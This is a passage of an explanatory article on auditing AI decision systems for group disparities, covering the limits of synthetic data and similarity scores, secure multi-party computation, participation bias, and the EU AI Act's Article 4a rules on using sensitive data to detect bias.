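Publishing the error counts reveals part of the audit's result. A file can only miss a disparity that exists, so readers can infer from a report of 142 missed disparities that the lender has one. To keep that private, a data holder can instead publish the share of the planted gap that survives, which reveals little about the original gap. Differential privacy guarantees also don't cover figures calculated from the real records without added noise, although totals over thousands of people usually reveal little about any one of them.

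If the audited company makes the substitute itself, someone outside the company has to check it, since the company could choose settings that hide its disparities.

### Why similarity scores are not enough

Companies that supply synthetic data often report how closely it resembles the original, for example by comparing the real and synthetic tables for every pair of columns and averaging the differences. This average can hide a large error in the one table the auditor needs, which shows decisions by group. A file with 14 columns has 91 pairs. If 90 tables match perfectly and the table of decisions by group is wrong by 20 on a scale of 100, the average difference is only about 0.2.

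Even a perfect score on every pair of columns would not be enough, because a model can base its decisions on three or more traits together. The lender's synthetic files would score well on the tables linking group to renting and group to moving, but they still lose 40% of the planted gap.

A synthetic dataset can have a low similarity score and still give the right result in a fairness audit. If the generator distorts a column that the model ignores, the score falls but the measured gap between groups stays the same. Similarity scores are still useful for finding obvious faults before the main test, such as a missing category or a group that has shrunk by half.

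### The test needs the real data

This procedure includes the baseline audit, so anyone who runs it learns the answer the substitute was supposed to provide. For a single question about a single model, the data holder might as well publish the baseline result with some noise added.

The test makes more sense when one check can serve many later audits. A statistics office could test a generator once on a company's records and then let researchers use the synthetic files for other questions. A regulator could check on one visit the settings a lender uses to make substitute data, and accept files made with the same settings for the following year. The result becomes less reliable as the model, the customers or the questions change, so the tester would need to repeat the test from time to time.

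Testing the generator on a similar public dataset avoids using the real records but gives weaker evidence. In Yuan and Wang's audits, the same method changed no verdicts on the hospital data but many on the census data. A good result on public data shows that the generator can work, while a bad one is a strong reason not to use it.

### Secure alternatives to releasing records

Auditors also have three practical ways to get answers from the real data without receiving the records. Each requires them to rely on someone else in a different way.

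| Method | What the auditor receives | Error added to the gap | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts | Totals for each group, with noise | Small for large groups, and known in advance | The holder's counts |
| Analysis inside the holder's system | Results only | None | That the holder supplied the right records and model |
| Joint computation on encrypted data | Results only | None | The third party that holds part of the data, and the people who share it |

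Noisy counts are the cheapest and suit an audit with a short list of questions.

An auditor who works inside the data holder's system can ask new questions along the way. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did this when its staff studied childcare benefits on the tax authority's laptops. If the auditor may not see the records, the holder can supply a synthetic file with the same columns. The auditor uses it to write and debug the analysis code, and the holder's staff then run the code on the real records. Errors in the synthetic file do no harm, because nobody draws conclusions from it.

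Both methods fail if the company never recorded the protected attribute. Joint computation, also called secure multi-party computation, can handle that case. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works for a company that is hiring.

1. After the hiring round ends, applicants can volunteer their ethnicity or another protected attribute through a service run by a trusted third party.
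2. The service codes the attribute as a number x and draws a random number r. It gives x + r to one party and x − r to the other. If x is 1 and r is 37, the two values are 38 and −36.
3. The third party keeps one value and the company keeps the other. Neither value on its own reveals the attribute.
4. To measure fairness, the two parties run a joint calculation in which (38 − 36) ÷ 2 = 1 gives back the attribute in encrypted form, so neither party sees it. The calculation adds up the decisions for each group and releases only the selection rates and the gap.

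The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses joint computation to measure pay gaps by sex and race without any employer revealing its data. The method adds no noise, which helps when groups are small.

In the version above, the third party receives the attribute before splitting it, so secrecy depends on the third party deleting both the original and r. Splitting the value on the applicant's device would avoid this. The method also releases exact totals, which can expose individuals unless the calculation adds noise to the final result.

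Joint computation also needs people to take part. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries covered by EU data protection law. When participants ranked seven features of such a scheme by importance, they put privacy first, in particular the type of information collected and how the scheme protects it. The purpose of the fairness check and the payment on offer mattered more when they chose between described scenarios. Participants preferred schemes that split the data between parties to schemes that only anonymised it, and they trusted research centres more than companies.

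People were more willing to share their data when they were asked for more of it or for permission to use it more widely. He and colleagues suggest that participants thought a bigger contribution would do more for fairness. The scenarios were hypothetical, though, and people may act differently when a company that has just rejected them asks about their ethnicity.

Uneven participation can make an otherwise exact calculation misleading. Suppose a company selects 200 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B. In both groups, 60% of the selected applicants share their data. Among the rejected applicants, 60% of group B share it but only 30% of group A do. The calculation then covers 360 people from A, 120 of them selected, and 600 from B, 180 of them selected. The selection rates are 33% for A and 30% for B, so the audit wrongly shows B as the disadvantaged group. The company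 knows how many applicants it selected in total, so it can see that selected applicants are overrepresented, but not that the refusals came mainly from group A.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

When no substitute is good enough, a company may want to use real data on ethnicity or health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits this unless an exception applies. Van Bekkum (2025) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that consent is one exception, but that valid consent is often impossible to get. A job applicant, for example, may feel unable to refuse an employer.

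The ban covers only what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation but not age or sex. An audit that compares women with men therefore needs no special exception to use data on sex, although the ordinary privacy rules still apply.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024, which van Bekkum analyses, contained an exception for providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market. They could use sensitive data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The exception did not cover deployers, the organisations that use the systems, or any system outside the high-risk list. Van Bekkum mentions a Dutch dating app whose developer had no exception to rely on, even though the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that it must adjust its algorithm to prevent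 discrimination.

In July 2026 the EU replaced the exception. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July, deleted Article 10(5) days before it was due to apply and inserted a new Article 4a in the AI Act. The new article covers the following organisations:

- providers of high-risk systems, as before
- deployers of high-risk systems
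- providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models

The exception for the last two groups applies only to biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. It does not require anyone to look for these biases. The dating app's developer could now rely on the exception if the app counts as an AI system.

For everyone, the use of sensitive data must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply:

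1. No other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would let the company find and correct the bias effectively.
2. The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. It controls and documents access, and everyone with access has a duty of confidentiality.
4. It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
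5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
6. It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

These conditions match the old ones almost word for word. According to the regulation's introductory notes, the exception should be available from the date the AI Act began to apply, generally 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies can use the exception to look for bias well before these duties apply.

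Article 4a gives journalists and academics no right to use sensitive data, and its fourth condition stops a company that relies on the article from giving them the records. Read literally, the condition also stops the company from letting an outside auditor log in to its system, so the company's staff would have to run the auditor's code and pass on only the results. A regulator or equality body with its own legal powers is in a different position.

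Van Bekkum adds that a company using the exception still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR, and considers a legal obligation the most plausible one. That basis is harder to argue for with systems outside the high-risk list, since Article 4a creates no obligation for them. Their providers would probably have to rely on a legitimate interest, which gives people a right to object. If many people object, the remaining data may no longer represent everyone.

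### The data protection authorities' opinion

The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025. According to the proposal text on IPEX, a document exchange run by the EU's parliaments, the change is meant to make it easier to comply with data protection law. The proposal replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary", as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

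The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 with Joint Opinion 1/2026. They accepted that companies may sometimes need sensitive data to find bias, but wanted to keep the strict standard, especially to prevent abuse by companies whose systems are not high-risk (Pingen, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*). In their press release, they also recommended allowing such use only where the possible harm from bias is "sufficiently serious" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

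Lawmakers restored the word "strictly". They did not adopt the phrase "sufficiently serious", but the limit to biases that threaten health, safety or rights has a similar purpose.

### Does a company have to try synthetic data first?

Under the stricter of two possible readings of the first condition, a company has to try synthetic or anonymised data before it uses real sensitive data. MOSTLY AI, which sells synthetic data, interpreted the old Article 10(5) this way, writing that if a provider can detect and correct bias with synthetic or anonymised data, "it is required to do so". MOSTLY AI has a commercial interest in that reading, but the text gives it some support, because the condition concerns whether other data could work in the specific case.

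On the looser reading, a company only needs good documented reasons, which could include published studies in which substitutes failed. The sixth condition requires the company to record its reasons but does not mention an experiment. The compliance checklist for recruitment systems in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this view. It includes a question about whether the provider used synthetic or anonymised data and, if not, why. Nobody appears to have argued in print that published evidence alone is enough.

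The stricter reading has a practical problem, because a generator needs real sensitive records to learn from. Van Bekkum therefore concludes that a company may need the exception just to make the synthetic data. Comparing the result with a baseline audit uses the real records again. A company that already holds the data can limit the intrusion by testing on a sample, as van Bekkum recommends. About 1,200 people in each group are enough to measure a selection-rate gap to within 4 percentage points.

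The weakness of the looser reading is that the published evidence is mixed. Zaccour and colleagues found that general-purpose synthetic files hid racial gaps, but Pereira and colleagues found that the generator AIM preserved them on simple datasets, and noisy counts have performed well for large groups. A company that cites only the failures would be open to challenge. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a government agency collects sensitive data for a recruitment system, and academics later show that census and archive data would have been enough to correct the bias. The agency would then have broken the law.

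A company that has never recorded ethnicity can combine its own file with census figures and calculate the range of gaps between ethnic groups that fits both, as Kallus and colleagues did. If the range excludes zero and the census shares fit its customers, the company has found a disparity without collecting sensitive data. The case for collecting such data just to detect the disparity is then weak, though correcting it may still require individual records. If the range includes zero, the company can record that as a specific reason why other data were not enough.

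The "strictly necessary" requirement also limits the choice of method. Van Bekkum cites rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that a measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim. Even if synthetic data is inadequate, a company may therefore have to explain why it pooled everyone's records when a joint computation would have given the same figure without pooling them.

### Supporters and critics

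Supporters of the exception argue that nobody can find discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group. In Van Bekkum's example, based on the Dutch student-grant case, the three traits in the fraud model don't reveal ethnicity, but together they may act as a proxy for it, and the agency can't check without data on students' ethnicity. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) calls the old Article 10(5) an underappreciated example of a right the AI Act gives providers.

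The notes to the 2026 regulation give two reasons for the wider version. Bias can come from how a deployer uses a system as well as from its development, and it can arise in systems outside the high-risk list. For example, a risk-scoring tool for permits or licences could shut certain groups out of public services.

The need for real sensitive data is not always as great as supporters suggest. In the real Dutch audit, Holstege and colleagues managed with aggregate statistics, but only because the national statistics office already held the sensitive data.

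Critics worry that the exception will make the use of sensitive data routine. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, argues that the exception allows sensitive data into many more AI projects. It also argues that pseudonymisation is a weak safeguard, because recent research shows that AI tools can easily re-identify people in such data. Its third objection is that systems outside the high-risk list escape most of the AI Act's other requirements, which makes misuse harder for regulators to detect.

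The last objection is the hardest to answer. The six conditions are the same for every system, but the company itself judges whether synthetic data would have been enough and keeps the record of its reasons. Without a duty to publish error rates or submit them to a regulator, a weak justification may go unnoticed until someone complains.

The European Commission and the EDPB have been drafting joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In 2026, EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė said the guidelines would cover bias detection and include concrete examples, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.
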